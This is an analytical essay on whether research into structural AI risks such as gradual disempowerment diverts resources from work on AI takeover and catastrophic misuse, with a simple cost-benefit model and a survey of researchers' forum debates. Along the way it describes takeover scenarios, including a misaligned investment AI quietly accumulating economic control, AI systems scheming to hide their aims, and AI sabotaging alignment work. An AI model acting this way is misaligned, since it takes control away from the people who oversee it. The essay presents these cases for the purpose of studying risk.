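# The attention-diversion objection to structural AI risk research

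## Structural risk, takeover and misuse: what is being compared

Some researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could harm whole societies work on how AI systems might escape human control, or how terrorists and hostile governments might use them to kill many people. Others study slower processes, in which competition between firms and between states leaves people worse off although nobody set out to harm them. Some of those who work on loss of control and misuse object that studying these slower processes diverts skilled people, money and policymakers' attention that their own subjects need. This is the attention-diversion objection. The parties draw the boundaries between the dangers in different places, so some terms must be defined before the objection can be judged.

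### Accidents, misuse and structure

Discussions of structural risk usually go back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the security site Lawfare. It argued that dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents, as most analysts did at the time, missed a great deal.

Misuse, on their account, means using AI unethically, most clearly with malice. One of their examples is the use of deepfakes, which are synthetic photos, videos or audio clips, for phishing or political disruption. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk arises when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions in a way that pressures even competent and well-meaning people to make dangerous ones.

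Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a first attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a government could lose that confidence and feel compelled to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI weapon was used and nothing malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is. They also drew a parallel, still disputed by historians, with the European railway timetables of 1914, which worked as designed but may have helped bring on the First World War by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation.

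The article's rough test for telling the categories apart is whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person or one engineer had behaved differently. If so, it was misuse or an accident; if the danger would have stayed about the same, its causes were structural. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the idea in terms of blame, saying that in a structural problem no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

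One event can have causes of more than one kind. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better engineering or different incentives might have saved the victim. A researcher who studies competitive pressure can therefore claim, with some justification, to be studying accidents as well.

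### Gradual disempowerment

The structural scenario at the centre of this dispute is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They later presented a version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

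Kulveit and colleagues begin with why large institutions serve human interests as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, and they consider this dependence the more important safeguard, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. Firms need workers, whose wages also make them customers, and about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and they can refuse orders. Culture has a similar limit, since beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities.

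AI could remove the dependence. Once AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that insists on human judgement loses ground to firms that do not. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI advisers do well, so their competitors copy them. Some years later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better strategy. A government that draws its revenue from taxes on AI profits also has less reason to keep its citizens educated, prosperous or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", whose rulers live on oil income and can ignore the public.

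Losses in one domain then lead to losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Remedies can also backfire by moving people's weakness from the economy to the state. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them.

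"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may be richer than today, but lose control over decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure land, energy or food against AI-run competitors. The paper treats a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, and says it could end in extinction.

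This argument doesn't require an AI system that plots against anyone. Each system could do what its operator asked, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that making individual systems obey their designers' intentions will not be enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and they leave to future work the measures that would show how far influence has already shifted. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to study the problem, says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

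### Takeover, catastrophic misuse and power concentration

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines an AI takeover as AI systems disempowering humanity by actively seizing power. He distinguishes it from two other routes to disempowerment: a group of humans could seize power with the help of AI, or AI could make the world too complex for people to understand well enough to steer. People worry about takeover because money, technology and political influence are useful for almost any goal. A capable AI system with a goal its makers did not intend (a "misaligned" system) would therefore have reason to acquire them and to resist people who tried to stop it. Bales takes the possibility seriously, though he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

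In catastrophic misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes the scale as national or global in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). AI companies' safety policies most often cover two forms of misuse, cyberattacks and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Here, "concrete risks" means AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. In both, one can point to a culprit and imagine a test, such as whether a model deceives its overseers or gives useful help to someone building a bioweapon. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these two scenarios have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI so far. Calling them concrete is not a claim that they are more real or more likely than structural risks. Barak discusses misuse and loss of control at length, but he guesses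 that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be what he calls a "hot mess", many smaller failures with no single event to blame, and he too cites the outbreak of war in 1914.

Power concentration means that a few people gain extreme control through AI. This could happen through a coup, which resembles misuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how military robots that replaced human soldiers could obey a single person or a small group. Power could also concentrate structurally, through gradual economic and political change in which wages disappear, income flows to the owners of capital, and governments lose their reason to listen to anyone else.

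In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson thinks most of their argument leads to power drifting towards a human elite. He reasons that if AI systems are aligned, their earnings go to human owners, who have every reason to keep control and have truthful AI advisers to help them. In his view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans firmly in charge. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at takeover and power concentration, but doubts that it is an important separate risk.

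### A misaligned AI in an ordinary market

Suppose a company licenses an AI system to manage investment funds. Training has given the system an unintended goal of increasing the resources it controls. It breaks no law and attacks nobody. It earns excellent returns, so clients give it more money to manage, and rival funds that keep humans in charge lose business. After some years, this system and others like it direct a large part of the economy, and their clients cannot withdraw without ruinous losses.

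This can reasonably be called an AI takeover. Bales counts money as a form of power, and a system that accumulates it for an unintended goal is seeking power in any ordinary sense. It is less clear that the system has "seized" anything, since its clients handed over the money willingly. This can just as reasonably be called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reward firms that cede control to AI, and they mention systems that might in effect own themselves. The forerunners they list for their argument include Paul Christiano's 2019 warning that training can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, and Critch and Russell's "production web", in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until human needs no longer guide what they make.

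Davidson would sort such cases by how badly misaligned the system is. Egregious misalignment leads to the familiar takeover story, while gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems are only somewhat misaligned and do not seek power. He also grants that many systems seeking power separately, with no common plan, could together disempower people, and he considers that route understudied. He is sceptical that competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves, because a human owner can compete just as well by leaving the AI to make money unsupervised. One of the paper's co-authors, replying to critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expected trouble on this point and thought the critics' assumption about AI rights would be the first to start breaking down. In the example, the clients own the money throughout, but it is unclear how much their ownership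 is worth.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test also gives a mixed result. Retraining this system would remove the danger if it were the only one of its kind, but would change little if rival firms would soon deploy similar systems because such systems are more profitable. A definition can't settle which case applies, because that depends on how common misalignment turns out to be and how fiercely firms compete.

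Usage is just as mixed. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, follows its title with the question "Could an AI takeover happen gradually?" The distinction between human and AI power grabs is equally unclear. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that some of the dynamics that would let misaligned systems seize power would also help the humans who control AI systems. Rose Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, reports the complaint that most takeovers would involve power-seeking by both humans and AI systems, and so would look blurry at the time. This ambiguity affects any count of who works on what. A project on whether AI systems should be able to own property could be classified as takeover research or as structural research, and a critic who classifies every such project as structural will find more diversion than one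 who does not.

### Talent, funding and policy attention

Structural researchers have asked more explicitly for talent than for any other resource. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for social scientists and historians to join the engineers and security experts already working on AI, and 80,000 Hours suggests backgrounds in philosophy, economics, sociology and political science alongside machine learning. These researchers write threat models, study how earlier technologies shifted power, and look for ways to measure human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make or the complexity of new laws. Some also work on tools, including AI delegates that would represent a person's interests in negotiations or politics. The field's own members describe it as small. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, whose author belongs to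 one of the groups it lists, says far too few people work on that topic and names only three main organisations.

Funding pays for those people, at universities and at nonprofit institutes such as Forethought. Policy attention consists of the hours that legislators, officials and company policy staff can give to AI, and the limited number of measures they will push through in a year. Structural researchers would like officials to require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI ownership of assets, tax AI revenue and make international agreements that restrain competition. Researchers on concrete risks want the same officials to require tests for dangerous capabilities, or to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

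According to the diversion objection, talent, money and policy attention are scarce, and structural research draws them away from work on AI takeover and catastrophic misuse, where they would prevent more harm. The stronger form of the objection is that structural research does net harm, while the weaker form is only that it does too little good for the resources it uses. Existential-risk researchers have faced a similar objection, that their work distracts from the harms AI already does.

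## The objection, premise by premise

The claim that structural research does net harm depends on three premises:

1. The priority premise: one more unit of effort, such as a researcher's year or a grant, lowers risk more if it goes to AI takeover or catastrophic misuse than if it goes to structural risk.
2. The spillover premise: structural work doesn't make up the difference by lowering takeover and misuse risk indirectly.
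3. The displacement premise: both kinds of work draw on the same limited pool, so more structural work means less work on takeover and misuse than there would otherwise have been.

The priority premise is about where additional effort would do the most good, which is a separate question from how large each danger is. Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is the most likely catastrophe could still accept the premise, on the grounds that nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. Someone who thinks takeover is far more likely could reject it, because many more people already work on takeover.

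The weaker form of the objection, that structural research does too little good, requires only the priority and spillover premises. If both are true, the same effort achieves less in structural research than it would elsewhere, even if no alignment researcher changes jobs. A critic who claims that structural research leaves the world worse off also needs the displacement premise.

### The arithmetic

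Let v_C be the marginal value of concrete-risk work, meaning the risk reduction that one more unit of it achieves. Let v_S be the marginal value of structural work against structural risk itself. The spillover, k, is the effect of that same unit of structural work on takeover and misuse risk. The displacement rate, d, is the amount of concrete-risk work lost for each unit of structural work added. One more unit of structural work then has

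net benefit = v_S + k − d·v_C

The unit gains v_S directly and k indirectly, and it costs d units of concrete-risk work, each worth v_C. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even displacement rate:

d* = (v_S + k) / v_C

When v_C is positive, structural work does net harm if d is above d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that v_C is 10 and v_S is 1, so concrete-risk work is worth ten times as much, and that every five units of new structural work displace one unit of concrete-risk work, so d is 0.2. Without spillover, the net benefit is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and the objection succeeds even though most of the new structural work displaced nothing. With a spillover of 3, the net benefit is 1 + 3 − 2 = +2, and the objection fails even though a unit of structural work does less than a third as much against takeover and misuse as a unit of concrete-risk work.

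| Spillover (k) | Net benefit at d = 0.2 | Net benefit at d = 1 | Break-even rate (d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | +2 | −6 | 0.4 |

Either k or d can be negative. If structural researchers persuaded governments to adopt a measure that made takeover easier, k would fall below zero. At k = −2, the work in this example would do net harm even if it displaced nothing. If structural research attracted people to AI safety who later moved into alignment, d would fall below zero and the objection would become an argument for more structural research. Those recruits belong in d, so including them in k as well would count them twice.

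The formula applies only to small changes, since marginal values usually fall as a field grows and its members take up the best projects. The value of the lost work can also differ from the average. A structural institute takes more away from work on concrete risks if it hires a leading alignment researcher than if it hires somebody who had failed to find an alignment job. The hardest problem is putting all the values on one scale. Weighing human extinction against a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing requires a judgement about what matters, which better data would not provide.

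### One researcher and a growing field

The objection is most persuasive as career advice. A researcher with offers from an alignment team and a structural-risk institute faces a displacement rate of 1, because they can't spend the same year at both. In the example, choosing the institute produces a net loss of 9 without spillover and 6 with it, and the spillover would have to reach 9 for the two choices to be equal.

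Even then, the numbers depend on the person. A political scientist may have little to contribute to an alignment team, in which case v_C for that person is far below 10. The team may also have another candidate who is nearly as good, so it would lose only the difference between their contributions.

For a whole field, the displacement rate can be much lower. Suppose 100 people enter structural research. Twenty would otherwise have worked on takeover or misuse, and the other 80 would have stayed in economics, history or another subject unrelated to either. The field's displacement rate is then 0.2. With a spillover of 3, each of the 80 outsiders adds 4, for a total of 320. Each of the 20 who switched also adds 4 but gives up 10, so together they lose 120. The net gain from the field's growth is 200, or 2 per person, but each of the 20 would have done more good by working on takeover or misuse.

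Structural research can therefore be good for the world even if a particular alignment researcher should not move into it. A critic who infers from the researcher's choice that the field does harm is assuming that everyone in it would otherwise have worked on alignment. Telling alignment researchers to switch because the field does good also ignores the work they would leave behind.

The same distinction applies to money. If a grant officer splits a fixed AI risk budget between concrete and structural work, each dollar for structural work is a dollar less for concrete work. A donor who became interested in AI because of its effects on jobs or democracy may not displace any concrete-risk work. The field's displacement rate depends on how much of its funding comes from each kind of source and on whom it hires. If the field followed Zwetsloot and Dafoe's request for historians and social scientists,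 that would keep the rate down.

### Claims that stop short of diversion

Critics of structural research often make claims about v_S or k but not d. A critic who calls gradual disempowerment too vague to study is saying that v_S is low. The complaint has some basis, since Kulveit and colleagues left measuring human influence to later work. But vague research diverts nothing from alignment if the people doing it would never have worked on alignment.

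Redundancy is another separate complaint. Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk, and in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he also ranks it as much less likely than the alternatives. His doubts are in tension with the diversion objection, because if gradual disempowerment largely overlaps with takeover, people who study it are partly studying takeover already, and k should be high.

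Some researchers leave structural risk to others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, covers misuse and misalignment in detail but puts structural risks outside its scope. It excludes them because the problems are complex, a single technical solution is unlikely, and deciding what counts as a solution may take a broad political discussion. It adds that better alignment techniques would at least make solutions easier to carry out, which is a claim about spillover in the opposite direction, from concrete-risk work to structural problems. The report also defines structural risks as harms that build up slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. This could support the priority premise, but the report does not use it to argue that anyone should stop working on structural risks.

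Disagreement about how to classify a problem can also look like opposition to working on it. A reader of the AI newsletter Transformer objected that damage to the job market is a governance problem and not a safety problem. The objection is about the label, and a funder could accept it and still fund both governance and safety work.

A critic can also rank one kind of work below another while denying that it diverts attention. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in a 2021 Astral Codex Ten post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had dismissed worries about superintelligence and stressed harms such as unemployment. Alexander said he found much of the research on present-day AI risks unconvincing, including the research on jobs, but he called short-term and long-term concerns natural allies and saw no need to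 disparage one to promote the other.

### Who asserts the premises

A commenter on the LessWrong forum made the diversion claim plainly in 2025, in a discussion of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. The commenter argued that putting extinction first also serves people with short-term concerns, but not the reverse. An aligned superintelligence would not be racist, wreck markets or prop up dictators, and a halt to AI development would also prevent or delay those harms. In the commenter's view, people who treat a short-term harm as the real problem are tempted to devise clever fixes for it, and even to siphon funding and talent away from alignment research, technical governance and public communication. They end up working towards a different goal, building the technology anyway as long as it doesn't show the one fault they care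 about.

This comment contains every step of the objection. It assumes the priority premise, asserts displacement, and implies in its last step that the spillover is harmful. It is weak evidence, because the commenter named no grant, researcher or project that had moved. The commenter's targets were also broader than structural research. They included biased models as well as economic disruption and AI-enabled authoritarianism, which overlap with structural risk, but not gradual disempowerment. The commenter also made a point that partly favors the other side, warning that rules against extinction risk would be hard to enforce during economic and political upheaval. If so, work that softens the upheaval would also help reduce takeover risk.

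No takeover specialist appears to have published a fuller defence of all three premises against structural research, and no misuse specialist appears to have published even a short one. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes as popular the argument that the AI safety community should focus exclusively on existential risks because the stakes are highest, but it cites nobody who makes that argument. It replies that falling shared prosperity and impaired learning could build up into a catastrophe of their own. This answers the priority premise, but not the displacement premise, which an argument from high stakes alone does not involve.

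Few people have stated the view in print, but more may hold it. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, published on Astral Codex Ten a day after his reply to Acemoglu, Alexander suggests that advocates of different causes may have a gentleman's agreement to promote their own cause, avoid attacking the others, and let the funders decide. A researcher who thought a colleague's project was a waste of scarce money might say so in a grant review but never in print. It is equally possible that few researchers hold the view.

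A related complaint is about reputation. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outsider's essay hostile to the movement's political strategy, says that people worried about extinction first called their subject "AI safety". It says that factions with smaller concerns, such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, then took over the name and tried to borrow its authority. If this account is right, one cause can take credibility from another. The essay's opening does not accuse structural researchers of doing this, and the charge would apply to them only by analogy.

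The other side makes the same charge in reverse. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* grants that a focus on extinction has value, but argues that it is counterproductive when it crowds out complementary research or erodes public trust. Whoever makes the charge has to show that one side's work is displacing the other's, and a shared shortage of money does not show which side is doing so.

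Some takeover-focused researchers reject the displacement premise. One, who works mainly on technical alignment, did so on LessWrong in reply to a post that recast AI safety as a never-ending challenge for institutions. He complained that the post seemed to call for work on institutions instead of alignment, as if the two were zero-sum, which he thought they obviously were not. He compared the situation to research on dangerous viruses, where one group should invent secure laboratories and make them cheap, a second should press scientists to use them, and a third should campaign against the riskiest experiments. In his analogy, inventing the safety equipment is not a waste of time just because a laboratory ignores it.

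The post's author answered that he had nothing against alignment solutions. He was addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, whose focus on alignment he considered out of proportion to its usefulness. He also thought it more likely than not that alignment techniques were already good enough for safety, and that further progress would speed up AI development and make misuse worse. So the two disagreed about the value of alignment work as well as whether the pool was fixed. If the author is right about alignment, v_C is small or even negative for the alignment part of concrete-risk work, and displacing some of it would do little harm. The replier thought future systems would make alignment much harder, in which case each lost unit would do a lot of harm.

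A third participant worked on technical safety because they were comparatively good at it, but gave almost all their donations to AI governance. A count of researchers alone would have put all of their contribution on the technical side.

The replier's analogy shows that the two kinds of work can complement each other, but not that there are enough people and grants for both. A small pool of capable applicants could force a choice between them even if both are necessary. The spillover premise is just as contested. In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, one co-author said that one reason for his interest was that he thinks the process increases takeover risk. A critic doubted that most of the paper's remedies would help against the threats he considered more plausible.

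### When two concerns compete

Two causes don't necessarily compete just because resources are limited. Alexander tested the idea that they do with odd-sounding arguments, such as that people should stop worrying about police brutality and worry instead about police who fabricate evidence. These two concerns are so closely related that attention to either probably helps the other. Economists would call them complements, like printers and ink. Obstruction in Congress and a pandemic abroad are so unrelated that concern about one doesn't much affect concern about the other, even though both take up newspaper columns. Competition is plausible only in a narrow range between these cases, where topics are related enough to share a pool of resources but not enough to help each other.

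He found competition most plausible when it was over money. A charity with funds earmarked for disability, for example, has to choose between research on cures and support for disabled people. But he denied that long-term AI research was taking money from work on present harms. If the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with existential risk, stopped funding AI research, he expected it to spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics rather than on algorithmic bias.

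This reasoning is less reassuring for structural research. Scholars who present gradual disempowerment as an existential risk can apply to the same kind of fund that pays for alignment, and they may recruit from the same fellowships. Structural and takeover research could therefore fall within Alexander's narrow band even if algorithmic bias and takeover research do not. It is still right to ask, as he did, what the funder would have paid for otherwise.

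His readers thought competition was more common than he did. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten contrasted debate in Congress, where time spent on one bill is lost to the others, with philosophy students talking in a stairwell at three in the morning, who can worry about as many things as they like. The commenter placed the attention of persuadable members of the public somewhere in between. Another proposed that the scarce resource is the public's patience with strange ideas, and guessed that campaigners get two or three chances in a generation to convince people that something out of science fiction is a real danger. On that view, a campaign about AI slowly taking over the economy could use up a chance needed for a campaign about takeover, though it could also make takeover sound less strange.

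A third commenter suggested that such trade-offs matter when a topic already absorbs a large share of the available attention. A small field can do only limited total harm, since ten structural researchers cannot have displaced many alignment researchers, whatever the displacement rate. But if the rate per person is high, the harm will grow as the field does.

### The causal steps that need proof

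Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru have made a similar objection to existential-risk research, and that objection has already received the kind of scrutiny that the one to structural risk research lacks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it as a chain of claims. The first is that existential-risk talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present harms.

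They then asked whether each effect exists, whether existential-risk talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment shows why these questions have to be separate. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that existential-risk talk caused the rise, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk had caused the rise, the extra money could have paid for work on present harms as well as future ones.

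The case for each of the other effects fails at a different point. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, which suggests that their prominence comes from wealth and power. There is limited evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google, for instance, publicly called biased outputs from its Gemini image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. Politicians do not always prioritise future risks either; California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

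Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they allowed for some trade-offs. Their examples are selective, and none of them measures how much work on present harms would have existed without existential-risk talk. A lack of evidence for displacement also doesn't show that displacement is zero. Their questions can be asked about the effect of structural research on work against takeover and misuse, but their verdict doesn't necessarily apply there, since they studied the effect of existential-risk talk on present harms.

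For structural research, the first question is whether there is any loss of takeover researchers to explain. Suppose that the number of takeover researchers rises from 100 to 150 while the number of structural researchers rises from 5 to 50. There are now 50 more takeover researchers, although their share of the total has fallen from 95% to 75%, which looks like diversion. Structural work has displaced takeover researchers only if there would have been more than 150 without it. If there would have been 159, the 45 new structural researchers displaced 9 takeover researchers, a displacement rate of 0.2. Nobody can observe the figure of 159 directly, so it has to be estimated from a comparison, such as what applicants did when a structural programme turned them down, or what a funder did with its money before it had a structural programme.

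Even a real fall in work on AI takeover would not show that structural research caused it. An AI company might have hired alignment researchers to improve its products, or a large donor might have withdrawn, and structural research might have grown in the same year for unrelated reasons. Showing causation would require more specific evidence, such as a funder that closed an alignment programme to open a structural one, or a legislator who dropped a bill on dangerous capabilities to make time for one on AI ownership of assets.

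For the objection to succeed, a proven loss would also have to outweigh what the structural work achieved, including any help it gave against takeover and misuse. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point about the argument that measures against human recklessness and malice leave little need to study superintelligence. They reply that its defenders must show why society should not pursue both approaches at once, and must give evidence for any claim that doing both would take too many resources.

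## Whether takeover and misuse are the better use of the next researcher or dollar

The case for the priority premise, so far as anyone has made it, rests on three claims: people are unlikely to lose all power gradually, work on the problem can wait, and research can do little about it. The argument has taken place almost entirely in forum comments, and it compares structural risk with AI takeover. Nobody in these exchanges gave a probability for catastrophic misuse, so the misuse half of the premise has hardly been tested.

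### How likely people are to lose all power

Davidson accepts that coherent scenarios exist in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved technical alignment, but he guesses they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The figure comes from notes he called very rough, written after a couple of days with the paper. He thinks the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to strike a deal once their AI advisers warn them. He could not see, concretely, how the presidents of the United States and China would end up with nothing.

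He then argued the other side. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, hundreds of firms adapting AI products for customers, and AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Customers want systems that flatter them and help them get ahead of other people, so firms stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths. Ideologies spread that excuse the handover to AI systems, such as the view that these systems deserve to pursue their own ends. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own purposes and return the rest to their owner.

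Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely, partly because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and he did not expect the older generation to die off in this scenario. One of the paper's co-authors answered that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and fall out of touch, and that the paper predicts almost everyone will lose influence in the same way. Davidson also doubted that slight misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would have years to work on alignment as the scenario unfolded. He thought they would probably solve it if they were honest enough to make progress, and he classed the danger from systems that sabotaged the work as ordinary takeover.

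Some of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agreed that disempowerment does require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson said that even under the first definition he was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so a better definition would not settle the dispute.

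Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whether people with formal power will keep real control. Kulveit pointed out that British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, although the king, who once had a large say in them, now has almost none. He expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Davidson asked why the people in charge would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Another reader thought the example worked against Kulveit, because English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a deposition, which is closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss of control.

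Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the scenario in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He doubts that the scenario is plausible if developers can align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost (a low "alignment tax").

He illustrated the point with two AI companies. Company A wants only AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants the humans who run it to control as many resources as possible. They start level, except that B is up to three months ahead or behind, with every value in that range equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, while spending a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping B's humans alive and letting them decide how the resources are eventually used. In a winner-takes-all race, B then wins almost half the time.

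If alignment isn't solved, B stops for a month to work on it, which Greenblatt supposes gives it a 50% chance of success. B now needs a lead of more than a month, which two of the six months in the range provide, so its chance of winning with its humans in charge is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. That is a third of what it was, but B has to stop only once. Greenblatt added that if B failed to align its systems, he would call that misalignment and not gradual disempowerment.

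Greenblatt was answering someone who had predicted that a group which let its AI compete without restraint would survive while its humans lost power. He thought their disagreement depended on whether the alignment tax is a one-time loss or a permanent one. Fifty years after giving up 10% of its resources once, a company still has 90% of what it would otherwise have had. If it instead falls behind an equally resourced, unrestrained rival by 5% every year, it has about 8% of the rival's resources after fifty years. One of the paper's co-authors, in an exchange with Davidson, expected such severe trade-offs between safety and performance that competitors would know how to align their systems and still choose not to. The question remains open because nobody can yet measure the tax on systems that don't exist.

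Another commenter gave a rival example in which two competing firms each spend $10,000 a month on workers. The first employs one human for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, while the second employs ten AI workers. Investors prefer the second firm, which cuts its prices and drives the first out of business, even though every AI in both firms obeys its owner. The commenter suspected that a state that paid its citizens an income could likewise lose to one that spent everything on power.

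Greenblatt replied that this did not affect his argument. Feeding everybody costs about 1% of world output today and would cost a smaller share in a richer world, so the humans who kept control could afford to keep the rest alive. He did not think a typical person should find this reassuring, and thought many people might die from bioweapons anyway. He was denying only that all humans would lose control.

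A commenter in the same discussion put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at around 40%. They gave about 20% to scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers, and about 10% to a direct takeover after developers had taken precautions. The 40% estimate does not necessarily contradict Davidson, because it includes power concentration, which Davidson considers much more likely than total disempowerment.

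Davidson's factor of ten therefore does not compare structural risk with concrete risks. He accepts that power could also concentrate structurally. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of extreme power concentration is 30%, of a catastrophe from misalignment also 30%, and of total disempowerment with aligned AI 3%. These figures fit Davidson's ratio exactly. But if half of the power concentration risk comes from slow economic and political change, the total structural risk is 18% (15% plus 3%), six times the 3% that his ratio seems to imply.

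Others consider disempowerment the default. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it the baseline scenario even if developers solve alignment, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. He assumes that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, so he could still think an early takeover more likely overall. Andrew Critch, one of the two researchers behind the "production web" scenario, went further. He wrote that most of the probability he assigned to human extinction from advanced AI came from processes that many parties sustain and that would continue if any one of them dropped out.

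These are individuals' guesses about overlapping outcomes, and most have no time limit. They are too weak to establish whether structural risk is the smaller or the larger danger. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says she wishes researchers better understood the relative importance of deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", in which states lose their reason to invest in people once AI does the work.

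### Whether the work can wait

Davidson's case for postponing structural work rests on how well people could respond once each risk became apparent, not on his probabilities. He argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be resisting any response. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would unfold visibly. Once it had begun, people would understand it far better and could use capable AI to deal with it. If it threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong incentive to stop it. He agrees that the problem would deserve attention while it was happening, but doubts that it is worth much attention beforehand.

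The argument for waiting could be strong. Suppose a year of structural research is worth 1 now and would be worth 10 later, with AI assistance. If q is the probability that research done later would come too late, the expected value of waiting is 10 × (1 − q), which is more than 1 as long as q is below 90%.

The tenfold gain is doubtful, however. AI may speed up the analysis of a tax system without speeding up treaty negotiations. For work that depends on political agreement, the multiplier could be close to 1, and then any real chance of being too late is a reason to start now. AI would also help alignment researchers, and Davidson expects AI systems to do much of that research. His case for deferring structural work but not alignment work therefore depends mainly on his claim that people will see disempowerment coming while they can still act.

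David Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, gave a reason to doubt Davidson's argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He expects the early years to look very good for the average person, with better and cheaper goods and services, and thinks there could be a long period in which people have little power but are under no pressure to give up more. In his view, the frightening phase comes after the machine economy has doubled many times and some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce. People would then lose the means to do much about the harm before it alarmed them, whereas Davidson's argument requires the alarm to come first.

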